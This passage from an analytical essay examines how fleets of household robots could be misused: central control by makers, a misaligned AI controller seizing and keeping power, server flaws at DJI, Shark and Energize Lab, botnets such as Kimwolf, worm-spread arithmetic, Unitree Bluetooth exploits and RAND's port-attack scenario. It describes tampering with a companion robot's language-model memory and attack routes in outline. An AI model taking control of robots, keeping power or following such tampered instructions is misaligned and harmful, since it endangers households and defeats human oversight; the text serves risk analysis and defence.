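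The danger also depends on where the AI runs. In October 2025 Musk said that Grok was far too big to fit in a car and that the models in Tesla's cars were less than 10% of its size. If robots follow the same pattern, a small model on board will move the arms while a larger one in a data centre does the planning. The larger model would be more capable of plotting, and it could communicate with every robot that relies on it. It would be a single controller in a much more literal sense than a million separate copies would be.

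For misalignment, then, the number of different AI models the robots use matters more than the number of people who own them. The earlier arithmetic for captured platforms also applies here, including the warning that ten brands may not fail independently.

The human and AI versions of the danger can also combine. Someone who uses AI to seize power because too few people will help also has too few people to monitor the AI. If the AI is misaligned, it could carry out the coup and then keep power for itself.

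### Why AI favours central control

If central control is dangerous, one might hope that the market would spread control by itself. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to expect this in the economy as a whole. He argued that no central planner could make good decisions for everyone, because the necessary knowledge was scattered among millions of people and could not be gathered in one place.

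According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, AI weakens this argument by turning local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy and by letting the headquarters process far more of that data. A household robot would collect the kind of knowledge Hayek had in mind, such as where a family keeps its medicines and when the children go to bed.

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, either a headquarters or local managers own the assets, and owning more gives either side more reason to invest effort. The coordination gain λ is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs all the assets together. Local autonomy α is the share of the return from working with headquarters that a manager could still earn alone, from 0 to 1. With two managers, and once headquarters can obtain local knowledge, central ownership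 creates more value whenever λ > 1 + 3α. The threshold for λ therefore rises from 1 when managers can earn nothing alone to 4 when they can earn just as much alone.

With more managers, the result also depends on how many assets the headquarters can handle. If N managers have one asset each and the headquarters can handle K assets, central ownership is better whenever λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). Suppose the maker is the headquarters, a million households are the managers, and α is 0.5. If the maker can coordinate 100,000 robots, central ownership is better whenever the coordination gain, λ, exceeds 15. If AI lets the maker coordinate all million, a gain above 1.5 is enough. Central ownership can still be better below these thresholds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

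How much a company gains from coordinating household robots depends on the task. It gains little by deciding when each robot washes the dishes, because one family's dishes don't affect the neighbours'. It gains much more by training one AI model on data from every home and sending it to all the robots. Economic pressure should therefore leave families in charge of daily commands and the maker in charge of updates, which is how NEO works.

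Companies took local decisions away from their branches long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the shop manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it.

Some forces favor local control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig noted that people were still better than machines at folding laundry and buttoning shirts, though makers of household robots are trying to end that advantage. Decisions needed within milliseconds, such as how to catch a falling glass, have to be made on or near the robot rather than on a distant server, but the maker can still write the software that makes them. Laws on data and competition could limit central control even where it is more efficient. Local owners may also no longer need a headquarters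 if it can copy its expertise to them, which is roughly what an open-weight robot model would do.

The model measures economic value, not safety, so it doesn't show that central control is a good idea. It suggests that dispersed control will often cost more and may not last without laws or buyers who insist on it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warned that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

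### Defence without a ruler

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, as a way to make powerful technology safer without putting anyone in charge of it. He argued that developers should speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as secure software and defences against disease, so that society has less need of a central protector. Buterin has compared the goal to making the world less like the Mongolian steppe, which an army can cross quickly, and more like mountains and rivers, where it has to fight for every valley.

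In a later essay, *Balance of power*, Buterin argued that projects should plan how to prevent power from concentrating as carefully as they plan their funding. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported his example of Lido, a service that controlled 24% of the coins used to secure Ethereum. He did not consider Lido a threat, because many independent operators run it and its users share in its governance. A robot platform could likewise be large without a single commander if its maker divided the power to issue updates.

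In July 2026, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, similarly argued in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* that no single entity should be in charge, not even a well-behaved AI. He compared an AI that looks after humanity and decides who gets what to a benevolent dictator. In his view, a model's good character is no substitute for democracy, and the United States owes its 250 years to checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents.

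Barak took inspiration from 1970s hobbyists who wanted to replace giant corporate computers with small personal ones. He admitted that AI is moving in the opposite direction, because more capable models need larger data centres, and he feared that concentrated power could be the default. Robots combine both trends, since their bodies will be spread across millions of homes while the best AI models may run in a few buildings.

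Neither writer was discussing household robots, and it isn't obvious that these robots would favour defenders. A short-range robot that guards its owner's home makes a country harder to conquer. But a robot that a self-driving car can carry across a city is more useful to an attacker, and Tesla makes both robots and self-driving cars.

Spreading robots across many owners could also arm factions. A political movement might persuade its followers to install the same software, and whoever controlled that software would command a private force. If 1% of ten million owners joined, the force would have 100,000 robots. Factions like this could cause massacres or civil war even if none could take over the whole country. Barak himself observed that bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian rule.

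If household robots are too weak to defeat an army, they are also too weak to protect citizens from one. The best reason to disperse control is therefore to keep a ruler or company from using the robots, not to create a militia of robots that could resist a tyrant. Dispersal has this benefit even if owners are neither brave nor well organised, as long as no one can command most of the machines.

### Owners who give up control

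Owners could hand control of their robots to a single buyer. Suppose someone wanted control of 500,000 robots and offered each household $499, the price of one month's NEO subscription. That would cost about $250 million, which a large company or a government could afford. Half a million bribes for a coup could not stay secret, but the buyer could conceal the purpose by advertising a discount in exchange for "remote management".

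Such offers may come from ordinary businesses. At Tesla's December 2026 meeting, Musk described a possible network in which owners could add their self-driving cars to a shared taxi fleet and remove them, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Owners of household robots might accept a similar deal to earn money while at work. Each owner would have a good reason to join, but together they would create the central fleet that dispersed ownership was meant to prevent. The right to leave would help only if a robot still obeyed its owner when the fleet operator wanted to keep it.

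A government could use force instead of money, ordering every owner to install certain software or face a fine or prison. Dispersed control would make the attempt public and slow, though still possible, because officials would have to find the robots and deal with owners who refused or only pretended to comply. With a central update system, officials could secretly pressure a few executives, and the owners might never know. Even a delay of several weeks could give courts, journalists and soldiers time to respond.

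### Command in an emergency

Delay does more harm when the government is trying to save lives. If a fault made robots attack people, or outsiders took over part of a fleet through the maker's servers, an authority that had to ask each household for permission would reach many of them too late.

Barak accepts that AI's dangers are real but warns against giving up freedom to prevent them. He notes that the threats were also real when there were Soviet spies during the McCarthy era and when the US National Security Agency was dealing with terrorists during Edward Snowden's time there. He thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it in either case. These examples show how governments can abuse a real threat, but they provide little evidence about an emergency that lasts an hour and requires only that machines stop moving.

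In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin himself considered a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. Large AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies. The system could not approve some chips while blocking others, so no government could use it to switch off only its rivals' chips.

A remote stop for household robots could follow the same principle. An authority that can only halt robots cannot send them to arrest anyone, so it would gain much less from abusing that power than from abusing the power to reprogram them. Stopping every robot at once could still hurt people, such as someone being lifted out of a bath, and a ruler might punish opponents by stopping the robots they depend on. But the need to stop robots quickly does not justify giving anyone the power to direct them, and a design that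 divides control could allow a quick stop without granting that power.

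## Taking over a whole fleet through the maker's servers

An outsider who gets into a maker's servers may be able to command its whole fleet. In 2026 researchers found security flaws that could allow this at three makers of robot vacuums and companion toys. Those machines could do little physical harm, but a household robot depends on its maker in much the same way.

### From the phone to the robot

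Suppose someone at work uses a phone app to tell the robot at home to unload the dishwasher. The phone usually cannot contact the robot directly, because home routers block unexpected incoming connections. Instead, the phone and the robot both connect to the maker's servers, which pass messages between them.

The account server checks the user's password and looks up which robot belongs to that account. An intruder on this server could register as the owner of someone else's robot. The message server then relays the user's command to the robot. DJI and Shark vacuums use a protocol called MQTT, in which each device has its own named channels, called topics, on the server. The robot stays connected, publishing reports on some topics and listening for commands on others.

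New software comes from the update server. A well-designed robot installs an update only if it carries the maker's digital signature, a code that nobody can produce without the maker's secret key. An intruder who breaks into the update server can block updates but needs the key to replace the software. With the key, the intruder can reprogram every robot that is online. 1X's Expert Mode requires a remote-operation link, which carries live video out of the home and movement commands back in.

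### One missing check

A message server has to check who is connecting (authentication) and what that person or device is allowed to do (authorisation). If the maker sets up only the first check, any customer can read data from everyone else's robots or command them. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the server's message channels, called topics, to private inboxes. Each vacuum should have its own, but credentials taken from one Shark vacuum could also be used to send commands to the others' inboxes.

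Encrypting the connection doesn't solve this, because encryption protects messages only in transit to and from the server. A connected customer can still subscribe to all topics at once and read every message. An attacker therefore has to buy one robot and extract its credentials, after which reaching a million robots takes little more work than reaching two. This is one way to capture a whole platform in a single step in the earlier probability model.

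### DJI, Energize Lab and Shark

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, found the first of the 2026 flaws by accident while trying to use a PlayStation controller to steer his Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI, and extracted the security token that proved he owned the vacuum. DJI's servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Lichtenberg (2026).

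Azdoufal demonstrated his access to a reporter from The Verge, whose story also appears on Digitpatrox as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. His laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in nine minutes. Using only the serial number of a colleague's vacuum, he could see that it was cleaning the living room and get an accurate floor plan of the home. Azdoufal said he had previously been able to drive the vacuums and use their cameras and microphones, which he tested with a friend. DJI had blocked that access to the colleague's vacuum by the time of the demonstration.

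DJI said it found the flaw in late January and issued a patch on 8 February, but that patch missed some servers, which a second patch covered on 10 February, about two weeks after the discovery. DJI told The Verge that the problem was solved, but about half an hour later Azdoufal showed the reporter thousands of vacuums still sending him data. His access was gone the next morning. DJI fixed a separate flaw involving the camera's PIN by late February and confirmed paying a researcher $30,000 for one discovery, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

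In October, The Verge reported that Azdoufal had also got into the servers of Energize Lab, which makes a talking companion robot called Eiliko. He could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet of 68,000 robots, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). He also altered the memory of a reporter's Eiliko and how its language model responded. The robot then claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Some safeguards still worked, and the robot advised against getting into a stranger's car.

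Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to the entire fleet at once, though his demonstration altered only the reporter's robot. Bliźniuk (2026) reported on 19 October, in *Ta zabawka może szpiegować wasze dzieci. Słodki robot nie dba o prywatność*, that Azdoufal and journalists tried more than ten email addresses and contacted employees on LinkedIn, but Energize Lab did not respond. The method matters for household robots because an intruder may not need to replace any software. If a language model plans the robot's chores, changing the model's memory or instructions could change what the robot's hands do.

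The Shark flaw exposed far more machines. A researcher known as tokay0 extracted a certificate from one vacuum and found that anyone holding it could send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon cloud region. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* explains that the vacuums accepted a message field called "Exec_Command" and ran the commands in it with full control over their computers. An intruder could drive a vacuum, watch through its camera if it had one, and copy the home's map and Wi-Fi password.

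Over 24 hours in one region, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices replied to a probe in a way that suggested they supported the command. He took control only of vacuums he had bought. One older version of the software had stricter permissions, according to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), so SharkNinja, the maker, may have introduced the mistake later.

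SharkNinja was also much slower than DJI. The researcher reported the flaw on 1 March and published it on 13 July, after the company missed its promised date of 10 July. SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July, 141 days after the report but only a week after publication. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

Unitree made a similar mistake with a humanoid. According to the security researcher Olivier Laflamme, the company's cloud service would give any logged-in customer the secret key of a G1 robot without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added the check in July 2026. The key alone was not enough to control the robot over the internet, because Laflamme's attack also needed flaws in the robot's Bluetooth connection.

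Nobody in these cases commanded thousands of robots at once, and nobody reported an injury. But the cases show that one customer's credentials can give access to a whole fleet. Attackers can also exploit many other robot flaws remotely. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that 167 of the 255 flaws in a database launched by the Robotic Hacking Community in December 2026 required no login or user action to exploit over a network. The database covers only flaws that researchers have published, so this share may not hold for robots in general.

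### Data that robots send to their makers

Makers collect a lot of information even when nobody breaks in. In *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre audited Unitree's G1 and found that it sent sensor readings and information about its internal systems to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. They also showed that an AI agent running on the robot could prepare attacks on other computers, including the maker's own servers. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) noted that, despite the paper's title, the researchers wanted to get companies to take security seriously, not to overhype the danger.

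Makers' promises about data have been unreliable. Energize Lab stated in its documents that it encrypted voice recordings and deleted them after processing, but according to Bliźniuk the data remained on its servers as plain text. The records included more than 31,000 children's profiles. The company's software had also built detailed profiles of adults, including one that described a woman as feeling isolated and having trouble trusting her family.

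This information would help an attacker choose targets. A map of the home and a record of daily routines could show where a government official sleeps and when the official is alone. The location of the servers offers limited protection. DJI said that it stored data from European vacuums on Amazon's cloud in the United States, but Finisterre told The Verge that an American server does not stop DJI's employees in China from accessing the data.

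### A faulty update without an attacker

A maker can also disable a fleet by accident. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon security software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

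Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed every time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. This was a common-mode failure on a platform with more than 200 times as many machines as all the humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Robots could fail in the same way, and a faulty update might also leave them moving unsafely instead of stopping them.

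CrowdStrike was a respected security company, and its update was genuine, so a signature check would have let it through. Better protection against intruders would not have prevented this accident. Sending the update to a small number of machines first would have limited the damage.

### RAND's port scenario

The most detailed argument that an attack through robots could become a catastrophe is in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND. The paper warns that a single software update could make millions of robots serve an adversary. Its argument concerns robots combined with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The attacker could send an update, exploit a flaw that many robots share, or give malicious instructions to the AI that controls them.

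They count self-driving cars, drones and business robots as well as robots in homes. The table summarises the harms they think different attackers might cause.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalking or threatening leaders and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare |
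| Organised group | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| Individual | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

In Vermeer and colleagues' main example, a highly capable state or a misaligned AGI attacks the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks. Other vehicles block the highways to emergency crews, and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and Vermeer and colleagues say the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity. Repairs could be slow if robots had already replaced many of the trained workers.

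The example depends on several big assumptions. The attacker needs control of several kinds of machine, probably from different makers, but Vermeer and colleagues don't identify a flaw that would give access to all of them. The server failures at DJI, Energize Lab and Shark each affected only one company's products. The attacker also needs a large supply of explosives and a way to load them without being caught. Vermeer and colleagues also don't estimate how likely the attack is, how many robots it would take, or how quickly the makers would notice.

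They also compare the number of robots and AI users with the much smaller number of US federal employees and soldiers, to suggest that robots will outnumber the people responsible for protecting the country. That comparison is of little use for judging the scale of an attack, because no attacker would control all the robots.

RAND's conclusions are more cautious than the example. Vermeer and colleagues say there is no consensus on when AGI will arrive. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they think existing security practices could reduce the risks if makers applied them properly. They also assumed that AI will make hacking easier, and there is more evidence for that now than when they wrote. Azdoufal found the DJI security hole with an AI coding assistant, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known flaws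 in a codebase without hints.

A scenario in which robots attack people at home requires fewer assumptions. Suppose the 673,816 Shark vacuums that answered the probe had been household robots, strong and dexterous enough to kill someone. If about one in 225 of them killed one person each, 3,000 people would die. The attacker would not need explosives, driverless trains or access to several companies, and a program written by a human might be enough. But the robots would have to act before their owners or the maker could stop them, and today's household robots are far less capable than this.

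### The US ban on new foreign-made robots

Vermeer and colleagues were especially worried about China, whose companies could supply many of the robots in American homes. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) later acted on similar concerns. On 28 July 2026, it added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a threat to national security. New models of these robots cannot get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before companies can import or sell them in the United States.

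The FCC had to follow the findings of a group of security agencies convened by the White House. The agencies reasoned that if the US depended on foreign robots, a break in the supply chain could harm the economy and national security, and that the robots' network connections could expose critical infrastructure to attack. They warned that hostile actors could use the robots' data to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

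The ban covers humanoids, four-legged robots, autonomous mobile robots and other wheeled or tracked ground machines, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). To be covered, a robot must be able to avoid obstacles, let a human operate it remotely, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), according to Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots*. These criteria appear to include most modern robot vacuums, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Restricts Future Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums*. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* lists fixed industrial and medical robots as exempt.

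The order does not affect robots already in homes, and shops can keep importing and selling models the FCC has already authorised. It does not restrict sales to the federal government either. A maker can ask the Department of War for "Conditional Approval" of a new foreign-made robot. The FCC added a limited waiver for software updates, since blocking repairs would leave existing robots exposed.

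The ban as written applies to every foreign country, though the Associated Press described it as aimed at China. It can also apply to American companies, because a robot designed and built in the United States counts as foreign-produced if too many of its parts come from abroad, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*. American parts must make up at least 65% of the cost of components through 2028, and at least 75% from 2029.

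But the cost of a robot's parts has little to do with who can get into its maker's servers. The largest of the three fleets with server flaws belonged to SharkNinja, which is based in Massachusetts (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). SharkNinja had given its vacuums overly broad permissions in the cloud, and an entirely American-made vacuum would have had the same flaw. The risk of a break-in comes from the remote connection and depends on how well the maker protects it, whatever the country.

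A company's location does matter if its government can force it to hand over data or send a malicious update. The FCC's rule only partly addresses that danger. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the new Covered List entry depends on where a robot is made rather than which company makes it. The entry alone would therefore not stop a foreign company from building robots in the United States with mostly American parts and controlling them from servers abroad, though other US rules might.

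The ban could also reduce the number of robot platforms in American homes. If future models from AGIBOT and Unitree, the two largest humanoid makers, cannot enter the US market, a few domestic makers may supply most of the robots there. That would protect Americans from some foreign governments, but a hacker who broke into one remaining maker's servers could reach robots in a larger share of households.

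### What a competent maker can do

The same servers let a maker fix a security hole for everyone at once. SharkNinja's repair took effect in the cloud, so owners had nothing to install. DJI closed the gaps in its first patch within two days. If 673,816 households had each set up their own message server with the same mistake, each would have had to learn about it and correct it, and many would not have known they had a problem.

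A maker can also spot attacks that no household could see. It is very unusual for one customer's account to receive data from 6,700 vacuums in nine minutes, but the owner of any one vacuum would probably notice nothing. A server can automatically block such an account, and engineers can then fix the flaw within hours. After its break-in, DJI examined the activity and said nearly all of it came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions".

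Many makers have been less competent. DJI was slow to stop Azdoufal, SharkNinja took months to fix a flaw that it could correct on its own servers, and Energize Lab did not answer. In the Robotic Hacking Community's database, only about half of the robot flaws had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. If robots are strong enough to kill people, a two-week repair is far too slow once an attack has begun.

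Some owners may prefer robots that never connect to a maker's server, and Tom's Hardware notes growing interest in fully offline vacuums. An offline household robot would be immune to these break-ins. But its owner could not use the maker's app from work, and the maker could not send urgent software fixes or warn the family through the robot that something was wrong.

The maker's advantage also shrinks once an intruder has changed the software on the robots. An attacker with as much control as tokay0 gained over his second vacuum might be able to block further messages from the maker. Fixing the server's security flaw would stop new break-ins, but the hijacked robots could keep running the attacker's software until someone in each home switched them off.

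## Botnets and worms that take over robots one at a time

An attacker who cannot get into a maker's servers can still break into robots one at a time, and can automate most of the process with software. Criminals already do this to simpler home devices. A botnet is a large set of hijacked devices that one attacker controls without their owners' knowledge. In the biggest recent botnets, a few people controlled TV boxes, cameras and routers belonging to millions of people.

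### How a botnet forms

Most botnets exploit a weakness that devices have when they leave the factory. A maker might give every camera the same password, or forget to close a remote-access channel that its engineers used for testing. The attacker's software tries one internet address after another until a vulnerable device responds, then breaks in and installs a small program. That program connects to a command server, which passes the attacker's orders to all the infected devices.

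Owners can make their devices easier to infect. *Large-scale activity of “Dysphoria” botnet targeting IoT devices detected*, from Azerbaijan's computer emergency team, describes a botnet of about 200,000 routers, cameras and similar devices. Dysphoria guesses passwords and exploits known flaws, and the team warned that default passwords, missed updates and exposed remote access make infection much more likely.

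The Mirai botnet made this method notorious in 2016, when it took over cameras and video recorders by trying their factory-set passwords. Its source code leaked the same year, and criminals still build on it. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes one new descendant. Cloudflare (2026), which shields websites from attack, classified 46.5% of the network-level attack traffic it blocked in the third quarter of 2026 as Mirai.

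### Aisuru and Kimwolf

According to the cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2026), the Aisuru botnet appeared in late 2024, and its attacks were breaking records by mid-2025. It was used mainly for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices send so much traffic to a website or network that it stops working. In October 2025 criminals used Aisuru to start Kimwolf, a botnet that could infect devices behind home routers.

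Kimwolf's operators used residential proxy services to get past home routers, which block most uninvited connections and had made devices such as TV boxes seem fairly safe from strangers. These services let customers send traffic through other people's home internet connections. Many households take part unknowingly, because the proxy software comes hidden in a phone game or a cheap TV box. The operators used these households' connections to reach other devices in the same homes.

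Krebs on Security (2026) explained that if a guest with such an app on their phone joins the family's Wi-Fi, attackers could infect the TV box and digital photo frame before the guest goes home. They could reach a household robot the same way if it accepted commands from the local network without checking who sent them.

Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security firm Synthient, worked out the method. By January 2026 Synthient could see more than 2 million infected devices, two-thirds of them Android TV boxes with no built-in security. In *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*, Paganini (2026) linked Aisuru and Kimwolf to an attack that peaked at 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds. If two million devices had split that traffic equally, each would have sent about 16 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage.

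On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the botnets Aisuru and Kimwolf and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad. Investigators seized internet domains and servers that the botnets used. The four botnets had hijacked more than 3 million devices and issued over 300,000 attack commands, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Their operators sold access to other criminals, and some attackers demanded money from victims.

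Two young people may have controlled Kimwolf, a botnet of about two million machines in other people's homes. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running it. He faces charges in Canada and the United States, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. The site had earlier reported that the other prime suspect was a 15-year-old living in Germany.

### What happened to the infected devices

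The authorities seized the servers but not the TV boxes. A device that loses its command server still has its original weakness, and often the malware too, until someone repairs or unplugs it. The Justice Department did not say how many of the 3 million devices had been cleaned.

The botnets' later activity suggests that many infected devices were still usable. According to Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?*, Aisuru's attack commands fell from 686 a day to zero overnight. They resumed in mid-April at an average of 521 a day, a third of the 1,559 before the seizure. By the end of June, Aisuru's operators were using infected devices to search home networks for more victims, and Kimwolf's operators had been doing so since at least 5 June. Bitsight counted commands rather than devices, so the drop does not necessarily mean that Aisuru had fewer devices.

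Kimwolf's developers had prepared for a seizure. Brundage saw it grow from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days after an earlier attempt to shut down its servers. In February 2026 Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new version designed to survive the loss of its command servers. Nokia Deepfield and Comcast (2026) reported that JackSkid's developers had also built it to last, unlike most Mirai copies, which they described as weekend projects that stop working when their server goes down.

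Other criminals wanted the same devices. The day before the seizure, Nokia's researchers reported a new botnet that was infecting TV boxes and deleting rival malware from them, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026). Krebs on Security (2026) reported that in July the FBI seized the website of NetNut, a proxy service that security firms had linked to another botnet, with at least two million devices.

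Cloudflare (2026) blocked 805 of the largest attacks, those of more than 1 terabit per second, in the second quarter. That was over six times as many as in the first quarter, but the number fell to 251 in the third. Attackers were also switching to methods that bounce traffic off other people's servers, so the second-quarter increase doesn't prove that the seized botnets had recovered.

Seizing a command server could interrupt an attack by hijacked robots, but the robots would still be in people's homes. Someone else could take them over before their owners knew anything was wrong.

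### When a worm dies out

Defenders can stop a worm without protecting every robot. The arithmetic is the same as for vaccination. Suppose each infected robot would infect R others if all robots were vulnerable. If a share v of robots is immune, because they have the fix or run different software, each infected robot infects only R × (1 − v) others. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, that is, when v is greater than 1 − 1/R.

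If each infected robot would infect four others on average when none are immune (R = 4), the worm dies out once more than 75% of robots are immune. With 80% immune, each infected robot infects 0.8 others on average, so an outbreak that starts with 100 robots ends after reaching about 500. With only 50% immune, each infects two others, and the same 100 robots lead to more than 100,000 new infections in the tenth round alone, as long as plenty of vulnerable robots remain.

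R depends on how quickly people react, because it equals the number of robots that each infected robot infects per day multiplied by the number of days before someone cleans or disconnects it. If each infected robot infects two others a day and stays infected for five days, R is 10, and more than 90% of robots must be immune for the worm to die out. If owners or makers disconnect infected robots within six hours, R is at most 0.5, and the worm dies out even if no robot is immune.

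Using different software on different robots also helps against worms. If ten unrelated platforms have equal market shares and a worm works on only one, 90% of robots are immune. A worm with an R below 10 would then die out, if it met robots from all the platforms at random. The earlier calculations for captured platforms leave out this benefit because they assume each platform has a fixed chance of capture.

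The threshold applies only to malware that spreads between devices. Kimwolf's operators sent their malware into homes through proxy services, and FastNetMon reported that the new TV-box botnet seemed to rely on vulnerable devices that someone had already identified. If attackers can reach every robot directly, fixing 75% of them protects only that 75%.

### Spreading by radio and over the internet

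Bluetooth typically reaches about ten metres indoors. A robot in a detached house may never come that close to another, so R would be below 1 and a worm that relied on Bluetooth would stop after a home or two. In a tower block, twenty flats might be within range, and if half of them had the same model, R could start at about 10. Even there, the worm would spread more slowly than the formula predicts, because neighbouring robots would keep trying to infect the same few machines.

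Robots come within Bluetooth range of each other more often in warehouses, repair shops and rental depots than in homes. Most humanoids today belong to businesses and laboratories, where several may share a room. A rented robot could also carry an infection from one customer to the next. A Bluetooth worm could therefore spread more easily among today's tens of thousands of humanoids than among millions in separate houses.

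Distance doesn't protect robots from a worm that spreads over the internet. IPv4, the older addressing system that most homes still use, has about 4.3 billion addresses. If a million vulnerable robots each had their own address and accepted connections from strangers, roughly one address in 4,300 would belong to a robot. An infected robot that tried 100 addresses a second would find one every 43 seconds, or about 2,000 a day. If it stayed infected for a day, R would be about 2,000, and the worm would die out only if fewer than 500 of the million robots remained vulnerable. Home routers normally block this kind of direct contact, but Kimwolf got past them in millions of homes.

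### UniPwn and UniBLEed

Researchers have found two sets of flaws that could let malware spread between humanoids, both in robots made by Unitree. No one is known to have used either set to infect humanoids on a large scale.

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an exploit that affected Unitree's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE RAS, it was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine IEEE Spectrum knew of. The weakness was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. An attacker within range could take full control of the robot's computer, steal its data and block new software. The infected robot could then find other Unitree robots nearby and infect them. The demonstration that the researchers published only restarted a robot.

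The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but it stopped responding in July. On 29 September the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who did not work on UniPwn, recommended using isolated Wi-Fi networks and switching off Bluetooth. He added that owners would need to hack the robot themselves to secure it properly, which few families could do. Makris was worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2 and had ignored the researchers' attempts to warn them.

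Olivier Laflamme disclosed UniBLEed, a flaw in the G1 EDU, on 27 August 2026. The G1 EDU is a separate version of the G1 humanoid, and the flaw lets an attacker who starts within Bluetooth range take full control of the computer that handles the robot's movement. Laflamme tested whether the attack could spread between robots using only two robots in one room, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). He also found a second flaw that lets attackers in through the local network. When he published, no software version was confirmed to fix either flaw.

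The UniBLEed attack, as demonstrated, depended on Unitree's cloud service giving out other owners' keys. The company fixed its server in July, which blocked that version of the attack for every robot without changing the robots themselves. UniPwn was harder to stop because the robots had built-in keys that Makris had already published, so each robot needed new software. Unitree's central server created part of the danger in UniBLEed but also let the company reduce it quickly.

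### A botnet with bodies

Hijacked TV boxes are useful to an attacker because boxes in a million homes can all send traffic to the same target. Hijacked robots in a million homes couldn't combine their physical strength that way, so a robot botnet would be bad at storming a building. It would be much better placed to attack the people who live with the robots.

Battery life would limit an attack that required robots to walk long distances or hold ground. If NEO could walk for its full four hours of battery life at 1.4 metres a second, it would cover about 20 kilometres. To occupy an area for days, the robots would need somewhere to recharge. But an attack inside the home might take only minutes, and since NEO plugs itself in, an attacker could wait until most of the robots were fully charged.

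Distance protects people who don't live with a robot, but not the owners who share a home with one. To gather a thousand robots, an attacker would have to get them out of their homes and along public streets, where people could see and stop them. A large city might still have enough robots close together for an attack. If 100,000 households had one and an attacker controlled 5% of them, 5,000 robots could be within a few hours' walk of the centre. Hijacked self-driving cars could bring them together faster.

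A healthy adult could probably push over a 30 kg robot, but a baby or a bedridden patient could not. The robot's strength also matters less if it can start a fire or turn on the gas. Firefighters can deal with a few house fires at once, but not with thousands across a city, so a coordinated attack could kill more people per robot than separate incidents would.

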